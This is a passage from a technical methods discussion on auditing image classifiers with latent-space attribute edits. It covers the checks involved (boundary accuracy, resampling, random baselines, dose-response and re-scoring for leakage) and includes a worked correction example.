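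For a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats deliberately trained to rely on water jets, the water-jet direction had 444 latent flips. The real classifier changed its answer in 109 of these cases, and 92 of those also passed the re-encoding check. Another direction, automatically named "hertfordshire", would have ranked second by latent flips alone, with 309, but only 4 of them passed both checks.

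Far fewer latent flips appeared in the decoded image for ImageNet photographs than for CelebA faces or simple synthetic squares. Bender and colleagues suggest that the representations of faces form one connected cloud, while those of photographs of two kinds of object form many separate clouds, so a straight edit may have to cross a gap. They did not test this, and they used different image decoders for ImageNet and faces, which could explain some of the difference. Either way, straight edits probably work less well on more varied pictures than the results on faces suggest.

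### What each check can catch

The first check is the boundary's accuracy on held-out, unfiltered codes, with equal weight on those with and without the attribute. This catches overfitting and attributes that the code barely encodes. If accuracy is near 50%, the audit supports no conclusion about the attribute, whether or not f's output changed. At 60%, more labelled codes can improve the direction, but the edits will still be long. Good accuracy does not rule out entanglement, a biased labelling network or the problem that Kumar and colleagues identified.

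**Resampling.** Splitting the labelled codes into two halves and fitting a direction to each reveals random error. If both directions have a cosine c with the true direction and their errors are independent, their cosine with each other is about c². Under the assumptions of the table above, halves of 5,000 codes would agree with a cosine of about 0.80 for the stronger attribute and 0.30 for the weaker one. The halves must not overlap, because shared examples raise the cosine. Braun found cosines above 0.9 for most behaviours between vectors built from 100 examples and one built from all 500, but the 100 were among the 500.

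Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, show that unstable directions can change a conclusion. They studied a common test of whether an image classifier uses a concept such as stripes. The test fits a linear classifier to separate examples of the concept from random images, then reports the share of a class's images for which a small step along the normal vector raises the class score. A random direction should give a share of about 0.5. Because the random images differ between runs, a researcher could get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another, and reach different conclusions. The variance of the direction fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of random images. The variance of the share need not shrink in the same way, because the estimated effect can fall on either side of zero for images on which the concept has no effect.

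If f's response changes sign between resampled directions, the researcher should not claim a sign for the effect until there are more labels. If only the size changes, reporting the range across samples is fairer than reporting a single figure. Resampling misses systematic errors because both halves contain the same bias. Repeating the fit with labels from a different source can reveal some of these errors. Braun's steering vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 when trained on prompts in different formats, though they steered about equally well on average.

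Moving a code the same distance in random directions shows how much f changes from the size of the move alone. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) used a similar baseline on a language model in *Decodability is Not Causality*. Removing features that both the model and a truth classifier relied on changed the model's output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for an equally large set that only the classifier relied on and 1% for a random set of the same size. Without the random baseline, it would be hard to tell whether the 6% was more than the effect of removing any set of that size.

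In W, the random directions should be differences between pairs of random codes, rescaled to the length of the attribute's edit, because an arbitrary direction would mostly point where codes barely vary. If the attribute's edit changes f no more than these directions do, the audit shows only that f is sensitive to movement in general. A larger change is still weak evidence, because in 512 dimensions even a slightly entangled edit changes f more than a random direction does. CAGE's significance test has the same weakness. Comparing the edit with edits of the same length for other attributes is a stricter test.

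To check dose-response, the researcher edits each code by several amounts in both directions and plots f's output against the re-scored attribute. If f responds to the attribute, its output should usually rise and fall with the score. Artefacts tend to push f the same way whether the edit adds or removes the attribute, and they may appear only after long steps. Bender and colleagues varied edit length on CelebA and found that short fixed steps barely changed the image, while long ones produced unrealistic faces.

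If f changes only at step lengths where the pictures look wrong, the conclusion applies to those pictures and not to ordinary faces. If f changes over a short range of step lengths and then levels off, the researcher can report the effect for that range. A smooth curve doesn't rule out leakage, because an entangled attribute would also change in proportion to the step length.

**Re-scoring all attributes.** This is the only one of the five checks that measures d·m and d·n on the pictures themselves. It also identifies null results in which the attribute never moved. When it finds leakage, the researcher can sometimes correct for it. Suppose the edit for A raises A by 0.5 and B by 0.3, and raises f's output by 0.3. A second edit, meant for B, raises A by 0.1, B by 0.8 and f's output by 0.8. If a and b are f's slopes on the two attributes, then

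0.5a + 0.3b = 0.3,

0.1a + 0.8b = 0.8.

The solution is a = 0 and b = 1, so the apparent effect of 0.6 disappears.

This correction assumes that the effects add up, and it works badly for weak attributes. If the researcher measures f's first change as 0.33 instead of 0.30, the estimate of a is 0.065. If the first edit had raised A by only 0.1, the same error would give an estimate of 0.48. In that case the researcher can conclude only that the edit changes A and B together and f responds to the combination. The correction also covers only attributes that someone has scored, so it could not have removed the effect of the earrings.
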